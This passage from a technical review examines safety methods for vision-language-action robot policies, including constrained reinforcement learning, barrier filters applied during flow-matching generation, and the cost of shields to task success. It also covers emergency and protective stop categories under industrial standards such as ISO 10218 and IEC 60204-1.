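Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20 percent of the cost of FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes the same starting model for task success alone. FLaRe's cost on the search task settled at 11.6, so the limit was about 2.3. With their step size $\alpha$ of 0.035, a policy with the same cost as FLaRe's would raise $\lambda$ by about 0.32 in one update. The cost usually fell below the limit within the first million of 15 million training steps.

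They tested the policies in houses that were not part of the training. Each cell gives the task success rate and the average cost per episode:

| | Search | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a safety penalty in the reward | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

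Summed over the three tasks, SafeVLA's safety cost was 84 percent lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was slightly higher. The penalty did much worse, lowering success on two tasks and failing to reduce the safety cost on the third. SafeVLA was also safer in scenes that made every policy fail, with an average safety cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also ran the pick-up policy on a physical two-armed robot, but they show videos and give no counts. In those runs, a separate vision system turned the camera images into object positions.

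### What a limit on the average allows

The constraint limits the average cost per episode, so a policy with a limit of 2.3 would satisfy it if 95 episodes out of 100 had no violations and the other five had 40 each. Zhang and colleagues report that training eliminated episodes with a cost above 10, but the constraint does not require this. It also permits some violations by design. On the fetch task, 20 percent of FLaRe's test cost would be 8.7, so a robot that averages eight violations per episode can be within its limit. A bump against a door also counts the same as contact with a hot stove, a simplification that the paper acknowledges.

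Once training ends, $\lambda$ has no further effect. The network computes an action and the robot executes it, with no check on whether this particular action is safe.

Tayal and Nambi (2026) found in *ShieldVLA* that SafeVLA completed 59 percent of episodes without a violation on a navigation task and 34 percent on the fetch task, compared with 45 and 15 percent for a policy without safety training. In the original tests, SafeVLA completed 86.5 percent of searches and 63.7 percent of fetch tasks. These are separate experiments, but the gap suggests that many completed episodes contained a violation.

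Despite its name, their own method, ShieldVLA, has no shield at run time. It trains a critic that, like the value $V$ in the Skittles experiment, estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Where the critic rates the policy's action as safe, training improves only task performance, and elsewhere it improves only safety. This keeps the policy from becoming overly cautious where there is no danger. Safe success rose to 68 percent in navigation and 49 percent in fetching. On another navigation task, it was 54 percent when the critic was used this way and 33 percent when the same critic supplied a penalty everywhere. But about half of the fetching episodes still failed or contained a violation, and these tests were also simulated.

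### Correcting a chunk while it forms

π0.5 refines noise into an action chunk by a method called flow matching. In the version for the LIBERO benchmark, the chunk $A$ has ten actions. At each step the network computes from the observation $o$ and the current chunk in which direction each number should change, and the program moves it a little that way:

$$A \leftarrow A + \tfrac{1}{10}\, v_\theta(A, o)$$

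The chunk is ready after ten such steps.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) adds a check after every step. The program sums the velocities in the unfinished chunk to predict the gripper's position after each action. It then applies the barrier condition between consecutive predicted positions, which requires each action to leave at least a tenth of the previous clearance. If the chunk breaks this rule, a solver finds the smallest change across all ten actions that repairs it, and the network continues from the repaired chunk.

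Suppose the gripper has 9 centimetres of clearance and each action in the chunk moves it 2 centimetres towards an obstacle. A filter that checks only the next action passes four moves and has to intervene at the fifth, with 1 centimetre left. Checking the whole chunk reveals the problem before the gripper moves. If the gripper has to be 5 centimetres further to the side by the fifth action, the solver minimises the sum of squared corrections by adding 1 centimetre to each of the five actions. That sum is 5, compared with 25 for a single sideways jump, so the detour starts early and is gentle.

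English and colleagues tested this on SafeLIBERO, the benchmark built for AEGIS:

| | Collisions avoided | Task success | Task success, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.69% | 50.88% | 35.75% |
| AEGIS | 77.85% | 68.13% | 43.75% |
| English and colleagues | 82.81% | 81.62% | 76.75% |

Supporters of this approach would expect the gain on long tasks, because these tasks bring the arm back to the obstacles several times and each correction by an external filter can push the policy further from familiar states. But the comparison with AEGIS has two weaknesses. The AEGIS figures are identical to the published ones, which were obtained with AEGIS locating obstacles through cameras, whereas English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator. Their method also differs from AEGIS in two respects, because it looks ahead and corrects actions during generation. *LIBERO-Safety*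 applies a barrier to the whole chunk after generation, so looking ahead does not require access to the generation steps. Testing a filter of that kind with the same obstacle positions would show how much the timing of the correction matters.

The robot also took longer, averaging 300 steps per episode compared with 262 for AEGIS. English and colleagues attribute the delays mainly to the policy, which produced neutral actions when its sensory inputs were uninformative. Correcting actions during generation may therefore not prevent all the stalling that unfamiliar positions cause.

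### Two kinds of time

The check after the tenth step works like an ordinary filter on the whole chunk, because no later step can adjust to its correction. If the solver succeeds, the finished chunk satisfies the barrier condition at every predicted position. But the real gripper is safe only if it moves as predicted and the geometric model is accurate. English and colleagues represent each obstacle as a sphere and ignore the forearm, and their robot collided in 17 percent of episodes even with perfect obstacle positions.

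*Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, an anonymous journal submission, describes a related method and claims a guarantee. Its barrier combines the margins $h_j$ at all steps of the chunk into one number, typically by a formula such as

$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\log \sum_j e^{-\kappa h_j}$$

This number is never larger than the smallest margin, so keeping it above zero keeps every step safe. The guarantee is forward invariance "in the denoising time", the time over which noise turns into actions. Once the chunk satisfies the constraint, further denoising cannot make it unsafe. The guarantee does not cover changes during execution, such as someone moving the glass while the arm is still carrying out the chunk.

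The project's page reports more than 150 trials on a physical SO-101 arm controlled by π0. The arm had to stay out of zones the experimenters had defined, such as the space beyond an invisible wall.

| | Safe trials | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Barrier baseline ("end-to-end") | 68.18% | 68.18% |
| Barrier during generation | 100.0% | 77.41% |

This is the best physical result for the approach, but if each method had about 50 trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as 6 percent despite a perfect score. Fixed zones also remove the perception problem that caused many of AEGIS's collisions.

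Methods that combine barriers with flow matching differ on whether to correct a path during generation or afterward. *Safe Flow Matching* (2025) applies barriers during generation in a motion planner, which produces paths rather than responses to camera images. *SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) argues that repeated corrections push unfinished paths away from what the network learned and can trap them at the edge of the forbidden zone. It therefore generates a complete path without correction, then corrects it. Its tests covered mazes, walking robots and manipulation, so the question remains open for VLAs.

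Generating actions in a few large steps also causes overshoot, as happens with barrier filters when a robot holds each command too long. For this reason, *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) caps the size of each barrier-style correction it uses to make successive action chunks fit together.

### Changing activations in a frozen network

An early course project by three Stanford students in 2026, which was not peer reviewed, intervened deeper in the network by changing its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The students left SmolVLA's weights unchanged and trained a detector to predict from the activations whether the task would fail within 30 steps. When the estimated risk reached 90 percent, a second small network added a correction to one layer's activations, and the policy computed its action from the altered values.

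The detector performed well on recorded episodes, with a weighted AUROC of about 0.91. But when the students added noise to the robot's actions in simulation, the policy completed 38 of 50 episodes with the correction and 43 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of an overall benefit. With the correction, success rose by 10 percentage points on each of two tasks and fell by 20 to 30 points on the other three. The system intervened in 84 percent of episodes, although the policy alone failed in only 14 percent, so it often interfered when the robot needed no help. The project also measured failed tasks rather than collisions, so it tested recovery more than safety.

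### Objections to a built-in safeguard

Retraining takes a lot of computation. SafeVLA needed eight H100 graphics processors and 15 to 25 million simulated steps per task, and a new base model would need its own training. Supporters can reply that this computation happens before deployment and that the finished policy adds none on the robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to reduce trial and error by training the policy inside a learned world model. Barrier-enhanced flow matching avoids retraining, but it needs obstacle positions and access to the network's generation steps, which the vendor of a closed model may not provide.

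Training also has to include the relevant hazards. When Zhang and colleagues trained in single rooms without the hazards they had designed, the cost on the search task rose from 1.9 to 5.0. For the fully trained policy, changing only the colours of walls, floors and other surfaces raised the cost to 3.1, above the training limit of 2.3. They argue that the benefit shrinks but survives. In building types absent from training, SafeVLA's cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe. SafeVLA also did better on five new categories of violation that GPT-4 had suggested, but the original programs already flagged at least 95 percent of those incidents, so this is little evidence of how it would handle truly new hazards.

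For a safety case, the most important objection is that a trained safeguard can fail together with the policy. If the network does not recognise a glass, it may steer the gripper into it, and the trained safeguard will not help. Hu and colleagues object that such a policy has no explicit boundary at run time and that its safety depends on the network's own probabilistic outputs. Barrier-enhanced flow matching partly answers this objection because the barrier is a separate calculation. But that calculation runs only when the network generates a chunk of actions, so it cannot react to a hand that appears a moment later. PACS can react to the hand because it checks the motion a thousand times per second.

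Supporters of constrained policies disagree about whether the robot still needs an external shield. Tayal and Nambi describe their policy as safe with "no shielding required", which is hard to reconcile with a safe success rate of 49 percent on the fetch task. Zhang and colleagues want the policy to be one layer of a system that also includes physical safety measures, and their results are more consistent with that use.

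How much safety training helps a shielded robot depends on which dangers remain after training. Suppose an ordinary policy heads for a collision in 100 of 1,000 episodes and the shield misses 30 percent of them, leaving 30 collisions. If training reduces the 100 to 16 and the shield misses the same share, about 5 collisions remain. But in most of those 16 episodes the obstacle may be hard to see on camera, and the shield could then miss nearly all of them. Running SafeVLA and FLaRe behind the same shield and comparing their intervention rates and remaining collisions would show which case is closer to the truth.

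## What interventions cost in task performance

Studies of shielded VLAs have found both gains and losses in task performance. In simulation, Hu and colleagues found that π0.5 completed 68.13 percent of episodes with the barrier filter AEGIS and 50.88 percent without it. When Huang and colleagues ran a filter of the same design with the same model on a real arm, success fell from 30 to 5 percent on one task and from 45 to 5 percent on another.

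These results are compatible because a shield can both raise and lower task success. It prevents collisions that would have made the task impossible, but it also moves the robot into states from which the policy may be unable to finish.

### Two opposite effects

In one scene of the SafeLIBERO benchmark, the robot has to put a milk carton into a basket while an obstacle stands close to the carton. Without a shield, π0.5 hit the obstacle in all 50 episodes and never completed the task. With AEGIS, it avoided the obstacle in 78 percent of episodes and completed the task in 74 percent. Hu and colleagues explain that in scenes like this, a toppled obstacle often lands on the target or hides it. In other scenes, the arm got stuck on a moka pot or a storage box.

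Two of the 32 scenes, the milk carton and a similar one with chocolate pudding, account for 29 percent of the total improvement. In the pudding scene, success rose from 6 to 92 percent. In the other 30 scenes, it rose by 13 points on average.

A shield can also lower task success by causing distribution shift. People who record demonstrations usually move the arm straight to its goal, so the training data cover a narrow band of positions. When a shield pushes the gripper out of that band, the network receives images unlike those it learned from. It may then choose a poor action, which can take the arm even further from familiar states. The robot may avoid a collision but still fail the task because it wanders or stalls until time runs out.

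AEGIS lowered the task success rate in 5 of the 32 scenes. In one of them, the robot had to pick up a bowl from a ramekin with an obstacle nearby. Collision avoidance rose from 36 to 58 percent, but success fell from 62 to 48 percent.

Both effects are visible in Agarwal's tests of a shield that guards the gripper, wrist and forearm. The reported rates for stationary hazards imply these shares of episodes:

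| | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without a collision | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Completed with a collision | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Failed with a collision | 38.5% | 16.5% |
| Failed without a collision | 1.5% | 21.9% |

Total success barely changed, from 60.0 to 61.6 percent. Failures with a collision fell by 22 percentage points, while failures without one rose by 20. Some of the episodes that failed without a collision might have failed even if the shield had been off. Comparing each shielded episode with the unshielded episode from the same starting state would help to identify the failures that the shield caused.

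### Results with and without a shield

The table gives task success in percent, counting successes with and without collisions. The real-arm rows for the sponge and drawer tasks come from InteR-VLA (Huang et al.) and cover policies trained only on demonstrations that followed the direct path.

| Shield and setting | Episodes per condition | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, stationary obstacles | 1,600 | 50.88 | 68.13 |
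| AEGIS, independent rerun | 1,600 | 60.00 | 64.88 |
| KNOWS, spatial tasks, obstacle in the path | 200 | 49.0 | 87.5 |
| KNOWS, spatial tasks, moving obstacle | 200 | 86.5 | 66.5 |
| KNOWS, object tasks, moving obstacle | 200 | 48.5 | 78.5 |
| KNOWS, long tasks, obstacle in the path | 200 | 47.0 | 35.0 |
| Multi-link shield, stationary hazards | 1,600 | 60.00 | 60.31 |
| Multi-link shield, six hazard conditions | 3,744 | 62.93 | 61.38 |
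| PACS, real arm, average of four tests | 120 | 79 | 80 |
| InteR-VLA, π0.5, sponge | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| InteR-VLA, π0.5, drawer | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| InteR-VLA, GR00T N1.5, sponge | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| InteR-VLA, GR00T N1.5, drawer | 20 | 70 | 40 |

KNOWS, the filter that uses the policy's attention to locate its target, raised task success in 7 of 12 settings and lowered it in the other 5, which included all three settings with long tasks. PACS, which brakes the robot along its planned path, left task success almost unchanged.

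Only the two figures within a row are directly comparable. On SafeLIBERO's stationary scenes, unshielded π0.5 completed 50.88 percent of episodes in Hu and colleagues' tests, 56.4 percent in *Your Model Already Knows* and 60.00 percent in Agarwal's tests. Agarwal reran AEGIS and found a gain of only 4.88 points, compared with the 17.25 originally reported. One difference is that Hu and colleagues locked the gripper's orientation.

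### Obstacles, scoring and the policy

A shield can improve task success more where collisions ruin the task. In the original AEGIS tests, success rose by 22.75 points when the obstacle was close to the target and by 11.75 when it was further away, in the path of motion. KNOWS found gains of 12.5 and 13.4 points respectively, so it did not reproduce this pattern.

The frequency of collisions does not determine how much a shield can improve task success. On the spatial tasks in *Your Model Already Knows*, the unshielded robot collided in 88.0 percent of episodes and completed 49.0 percent when an obstacle was in its path. When the obstacle was moving, the robot collided almost as often, in 84.5 percent of episodes, but completed 86.5 percent. Most collisions with the moving obstacle evidently left the task feasible, so preventing them could add little to the success rate, and the corrections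 lowered it by 20 points.

In Agarwal's results, the shield's effect also varied with the hazard's motion. The shield raised success from 53.53 to 60.26 percent when the hazard stood still, but lowered it from 65.38 to 58.49 percent when the hazard moved 15 centimetres away and stopped.

The measured effect on task performance depends just as much on scoring. In all five studies, a robot that collides with something can continue and still succeed by finishing the task. The unshielded π0.5 in the sponge task collided in every run but completed 30 percent of them. If a collision ended the run, the same filter would appear to raise success from 0 to 5 percent. Similarly, KNOWS lowered ordinary success on all three groups of long tasks but raised safe success, for example from 14.5 to 24.0 percent with an obstacle in the path.

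A yes-or-no collision count also doesn't measure severity. SafeLIBERO counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre. In Agarwal's stationary scenes, the unshielded robot displaced the hazard by a median of 14.8 centimetres, compared with 3.3 centimetres in the collisions that remained with the shield.

How much a filter reduces task success also depends on the base policy. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on the same demonstrations and used the same filter, but on the sponge task GR00T completed 8 of 20 filtered runs and π0.5 only one. Römer and colleagues found that a barrier filter did much worse than PACS with a policy trained on only 50 demonstrations. A policy that has learned only one route has few alternatives when a filter blocks that route.

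### Demonstrations that prepare the policy for a shield

Huang and colleagues tested whether better demonstrations could solve this problem. They used a Franka arm and two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer. Every policy learned from 50 direct demonstrations of its task plus 150 more, which differed between groups:

- Normal: another 150 demonstrations of the direct path.
- Diverse: paths that curved or shifted to the left or right, with no obstacle in the way.
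- Multi: paths above, to the left or to the right of an obstacle that blocked the direct route.

An obstacle blocked the direct path in every test run. The normal policies always hit it without the filter, but no policy collided in any of its 20 runs per task once the filter was added. For π0.5, however, the filter reduced success to one run in 20 on both tasks. A progress score that gives credit for partial completion fell from 0.38 to 0.13 on the sponge task, so the robot usually failed early.

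Training on varied demonstrations restored task success with the filter on. The diverse π0.5 policy completed 65 percent of sponge runs and 75 percent of drawer runs, and the diverse GR00T policy completed 75 and 70 percent. The multi policies completed 75 percent of sponge runs and 90 percent of drawer runs with either model. None of these runs had a collision, so the safe success rates are the same. The diverse demonstrations are especially useful in practice because people could record them without knowing the hazard in advance or running the filter.

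The authors' explanation is about coverage. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the direct demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the additional ones, and $p_S$ the distribution of states that the robot visits with the filter on. They measure the distance between two distributions as

$$\text{TV}(q,r) = \int |q(s)-r(s)|\,ds$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. If a share $\beta$ of the data comes from the additional demonstrations, the mixture is $p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\beta)p_0 + \beta p_\nu$, and the triangle inequality gives

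$$\text{TV}(p_{\text{mix}},p_S) \leq (1-\beta)\,\text{TV}(p_0,p_S) + \beta\,\text{TV}(p_\nu,p_S)$$

In this experiment $\beta$ is 0.75. If the direct demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 from the filtered states and the varied ones are at 0.8, the mixture is at most $0.25 \times 1.6 + 0.75 \times 0.8 = 1.0$ away, closer than the direct demonstrations alone.

The proof assumes that the varied demonstrations are closer to the filtered states, but this assumption needs evidence. It also treats $p_S$ as fixed, although retraining changes the policy and therefore where the filter sends the robot. Even if the demonstrations cover more of the right states, the policy may still choose bad actions in them. The experiments measure success rather than these distances, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

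That indirect support is fairly broad, though. With the amount of data held constant, safe success on the sponge task rose as the demonstrations included more ways around the obstacle. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, the two varied strategies still reached 50 and 60 percent safe success, compared with 5 percent for direct demonstrations. The benefit also transferred between tasks. A π0.5 policy trained on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations of the drawer task closed the drawer safely in 65 percent of runs, again compared with 5 percent.

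Huang and colleagues also changed the obstacle's size, type and location. Both varied strategies beat the filtered normal policy by at least 20 percentage points in each of these settings. They completed at least 55 percent of runs when two obstacles blocked the sponge or an unfamiliar gooseneck object blocked the drawer, while the normal policy completed 0 and 5 percent, respectively.

The better-trained policies still needed the filter. Without it, the diverse π0.5 policy avoided collisions in 80 percent of sponge runs and the multi policy in 65 percent. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50 and 35 percent. The multi policy collided more often even though its training included explicit avoidance demonstrations, but a gap of three runs in 20 may be due to chance.

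With 20 runs per condition, some of the other differences are also uncertain. If the filter had no effect on success, a gap as large as the fall from 6 successes to 1 with the sponge would still occur in about one experiment in 11. A gap as large as the fall from 9 to 1 with the drawer would occur in about one in 120, and one as large as GR00T's fall from 14 to 8 would occur in about one in nine. The recovery of π0.5 from 1 success to 13 or more is much too large to be plausibly due to luck. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

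*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) instead trains the policy by reinforcement learning with the deployment filter already active. The policy can learn from the consequences of each override and find strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. This training covers the states that the filter actually produces, but it has to be done with that particular filter. Huang and colleagues' method needs neither practice runs nor a specific filter, although it requires guessing which variations will be useful.

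### How often, how far and for how long

The intervention rate, the usual measure of how much a shield interferes, is by itself a poor guide to how much the shield reduces task performance. Agarwal's barrier corrected about a quarter of control steps without significantly changing task success. The general filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* intervened in only about 18 percent of steps in the grabbing task, but the robot completed just 40 percent of episodes.

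The size and duration of corrections also matter. Suppose two shields each change 20 of an episode's 200 steps, an intervention rate of 10 percent. One shortens 20 scattered movements by a millimetre each. The other moves the gripper a centimetre to the same side at 20 consecutive steps, which puts it 20 centimetres off its path. Only the second is likely to take the policy into unfamiliar states.

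A report could give the average size of a correction, $\|a_{\text{exec}} - a_{\text{nom}}\|$ over the corrected steps, and the length of the longest run of consecutive corrections. It should treat translation, rotation and gripper commands separately, since a millimetre and a degree have no common scale. A high intervention rate can also result from a failure rather than cause it. If the arm gets stuck in front of an obstacle and the policy keeps proposing the same motion, the shield intervenes at every remaining step.

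Delay is the more informative measure for a braking shield because the arm stays on its path. Successful sorting runs with a person nearby averaged 32.6 seconds with PACS and 35.8 seconds with the barrier filter. Römer and colleagues observed that a policy usually needed a few seconds to recover from an unfamiliar state. With nobody nearby, PACS shortened the task from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds because its planner computes a faster motion through the policy's waypoints. This speedup is unrelated to safety and can hide some of the time lost to braking.

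### Margin, gain and threshold

An engineer can make the same shield more or less cautious. In a barrier filter, the main settings are the margin around the obstacle and the gain $\alpha$, which limits how fast the robot may approach that margin. For a stationary obstacle, the barrier condition $\dot h \geq -\alpha h$ means that

$$\frac{h}{-\dot h} \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

whenever the robot is approaching. The left side is the time until the robot would reach the margin at its current speed. The gain therefore sets a minimum time to contact, which is 0.1 seconds for AEGIS's value of 10.

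Suppose a gripper approaches an obstacle at 20 centimetres per second and has to get from 10 centimetres away to 1 centimetre away. Without a filter this takes 0.45 seconds. The following values assume that the filter updates continuously and has no extra margin:

| Gain α | Filter starts to act at | Time needed | Share of approach with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 cm | 0.47 s | 15% |
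| 5 | 4 cm | 0.58 s | 48% |
| 2 | 10 cm | 1.15 s | 100% |

The forbidden region is the same in all three rows. A lower gain makes the task take longer and raises the intervention rate, but it leaves more margin for late measurements and tracking errors.

A larger margin can make the task impossible. If the target is 4 centimetres from a milk carton and the gripper must stay 5 centimetres away from the carton, the robot cannot reach the target at any gain. Guarding more of the arm has a similar effect, because more parts have to fit through the same gap. When Agarwal added the wrist and forearm to a gripper-only shield, task success in stationary scenes fell from 65.62 to 61.62 percent, though not by a statistically significant amount.

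Learned filters have comparable settings. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a reinforcement-learning policy, not a VLA, to move objects such as a wineglass and a knife into randomly chosen positions in a robot hand. A learned filter adds corrections to keep the hand from dropping the object, and a single weight determines how conservative the filter is. With motion capture tracking the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4 but also lowered the share of goals reached from 95.2 to 91.5 percent.

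If Chuang and colleagues split their 4,800 goals equally, so that each of the two policies attempted 1,200 with the filter and 1,200 without it, these figures correspond to about 44 missed goals for 12 prevented drops. Missing almost four goals to prevent one drop is worthwhile for a wineglass but probably not for a rubber duck, and the test objects included both.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a decision threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that an action causes harm, $C_h$ the cost of that harm and $C_n$ the cost of a needless intervention. If intervening reliably prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

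$$p > \frac{C_n}{C_n + C_h}$$

If a needless intervention wastes one minute and a broken glass takes 19 minutes to clean up, the threshold for intervening is a 5 percent chance of breakage. This rule only works if the predicted probabilities are accurate, and an intervention that disrupts the rest of the task wastes much more time than a brief pause.

Needless interventions can outnumber useful ones even with a good detector. Suppose 10 of 1,000 action chunks are unsafe, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the safe chunks. It then interrupts the robot about 59 times, about 50 of them needlessly. Tests in which every scene contains a hazard underestimate this problem.

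### How the F-16 avoids nuisance interventions

Designers of the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) faced the same trade-off. The system predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and takes control to fly it upwards. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and had to do so early enough for the pilot to react, which made them prone to nuisance warnings.

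The requirements for Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why preventing nuisance warnings ranks above recovering the aircraft. A pilot has cause to distrust a system that keeps taking control of the aircraft for no good reason. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, recovery manoeuvres that matched how pilots preferred to fly, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

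The developers had pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles to find the right moment to intervene. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, pilots did not want to get within about 1.5 seconds of impact. The developers designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, since taking over earlier would interfere with the mission. The system uses time to impact because a fixed altitude can be too low for a fast, steep dive. The barrier gain works on the same principle.

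Better predictions can also improve both sides of the trade-off. Edwards Air Force Base reports that after more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in a 2010 test project, engineers adjusted the trajectory predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers to widen protection and reduce nuisance activations. The system has since saved lives in service, including that of a trainee pilot who lost consciousness under high acceleration (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

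The method is harder to apply to a robot arm. Pilots rarely need to fly within a second of hitting the ground, so the system can wait until a crash is that close, when almost any intervention is justified. A robot reaching for a milk carton routinely comes within centimetres of objects it should not touch, and its normal motion may look like the start of a collision. A conscious pilot can also resume the mission after a recovery, but a VLA may be unable to continue from where the shield leaves it.

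### What a fair report needs

A fair report of the trade-off gives results with and without the shield, from the same starting states, for all four combinations of task success or failure and collision or no collision. It defines a collision and specifies whether one ends the episode. It also includes scenes without a hazard, where any drop in success or extra time caused by the shield brings no safety benefit. SafeLIBERO cannot be used to measure these losses because every scene has an obstacle.

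Papers should report how often interventions occur, how large they are, how long they last and what share were unnecessary. In a simulator, researchers can estimate that share by restoring the state before each intervention and running the original action instead. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, notes that intervention figures depend heavily on calibration and thresholds, so papers should also specify the detector and the data used to calibrate it. Results at several margins or thresholds are more useful than results at one, because a hospital and a warehouse may want different settings.

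Researchers who claim that a shield barely reduces task success need enough runs to detect a small drop. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 60 to 55 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, they need about 1,500 independent runs with the shield and 1,500 without it. Pairing runs from the same starting state can reduce that number, but with 20 runs per condition they can detect only very large effects.

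## When the robot should halt and what a safe halt is

A halt interrupts a task more than any other intervention, but engineers trust it most. Functional-safety engineers, who design machines' protective systems, want a stop that is simple enough to certify and does not depend on the robot's model. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 percent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. If the same model also decided when to stop, some of those mistakes could be missed stops.

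Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. For example, an arm that freezes while pouring boiling water keeps pouring, which could injure someone.

### Stop types and stop categories

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while a protective stop is automatic. For example, a laser scanner might detect someone's leg and signal the arm to stop. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. ABB's manual *Robot stopping functions* forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for safeguards. An emergency stop button only helps if somebody notices the danger, can reach the button and knows what it does.

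According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over the safety fence around a robot at a Japanese plant in 1981 and accidentally activated the arm, which crushed him. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power, but his colleagues did not know this and could not help him until someone managed to switch the robot off.

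ISO 10218-1, the part of the industrial robot standard that covers the robot itself, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops (ISO, 2025). Operators use the normal stop in everyday work. IBF Solutions notes that the new edition requires a safety function for this stop too.

The trigger does not determine how the robot comes to rest. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and the same company's *Glossary* describe how they work on a robot arm:

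| Category | How the arm stops | Drive power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each joint brakes as fast as it can | Off immediately |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm along its planned path | Off once the arm is still |
| 2 | The motors slow the arm along its planned path | Stays on |

In a category 0 stop, some joints may come to rest before others, so a gripper following a curve around a glass can leave the curve and hit the glass. Universal Robots uses this stop when the robot exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of the control system has a fault.

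A category 1 stop keeps the gripper on its planned path, but it relies on the motors and their controller for a little longer. ABB's IRC5 controller uses category 1 by default and removes drive power after about 1 second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*. If a fault kept the motors from braking, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second could travel 50 centimetres in that time.

A Category 2 stop leaves the arm ready to continue, but a control fault could set it moving again. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out Category 2 for shutting down a machine in a dangerous situation. If a robot waits under power, a separate safety function, which ISO 10218-1 calls monitored standstill, can check that it stays still.

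### How reliable a stop has to be

A stop function fails dangerously if the robot keeps moving when it should stop. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), by two specialists at the automation company KEBA, explains the limits on such failures and was written while the standard was still a draft. The previous edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, with a Category 3 circuit, which means that no single fault may disable the function. Category 3 is unrelated to stop categories 0 to 2.

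The draft added two alternatives based on SIL 2, a comparable level from another standard. One requires hardware that still works after any single fault. The other allows simpler hardware if the rate of dangerous failures is below $4.43 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, about one failure in 258 years of continuous operation.

Engineers can calculate such a rate for a circuit from the known failure rates of its relays and switches. They have no comparable method for a VLA, so they would have to test it. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a VLA meets the same limit would take about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure, or nearly eight years with 100 robots running day and night. They would have to start the test again for each new version of the model.

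Running two copies of a VLA does not help much either, because both will probably make the same mistake when they receive the same misleading image. Duplication works better for relays, which rarely fail at the same moment.

### Keeping the stop path separate

Engineers give the stop its own path to the motors. A safety controller with its own sensors can cut the drive power whatever the VLA is doing. The VLA and its shield can send this controller a stop request, but they cannot block a stop.

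Research shields don't have this independence. Agarwal runs the policy and the barrier filter on the same laptop processor, with the policy on its graphics unit and the filter on its main cores, so a crash of that computer could disable both. The KNOWS filter from *Your Model Already Knows* relies on the policy's attention, so if the policy reaches for the wrong object, the filter may fail to guard that object. These shields can still prevent many collisions, but the robot needs another way to stop when they fail.

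MMH's *Wireless e-stop technology improves safety around warehouse robots* describes a simple, independent way to stop robots. A warehouse had several mobile robots in each of its large caged areas, and employees had to chase down each robot to press its stop button. The supplier put a transmitter on the cage door and a receiver on every robot. Opening the door now stops all of them, through a system built to Category 3 and performance level d. The system needs no camera or neural network, but it also stops robots that are far from the person.

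Several companies say they can make stops more selective without giving up this reliability. These are their own claims:

- NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026 and argues that safety must become AI-driven as robots leave their cages. Its IGX Thor computer nevertheless contains a "safety island" with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, physically isolated from the main processors.
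- Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building IGX Thor and the Halos software into its system for detecting people, according to NVIDIA.
- FORT Robotics (2026) uses NVIDIA's design to add cameras mounted on the building, so that robots slow down less often when nobody is at risk.
- Mantis Robotics (2026) sells an arm that detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. The company reports 47 safety functions, all certified to performance level d.

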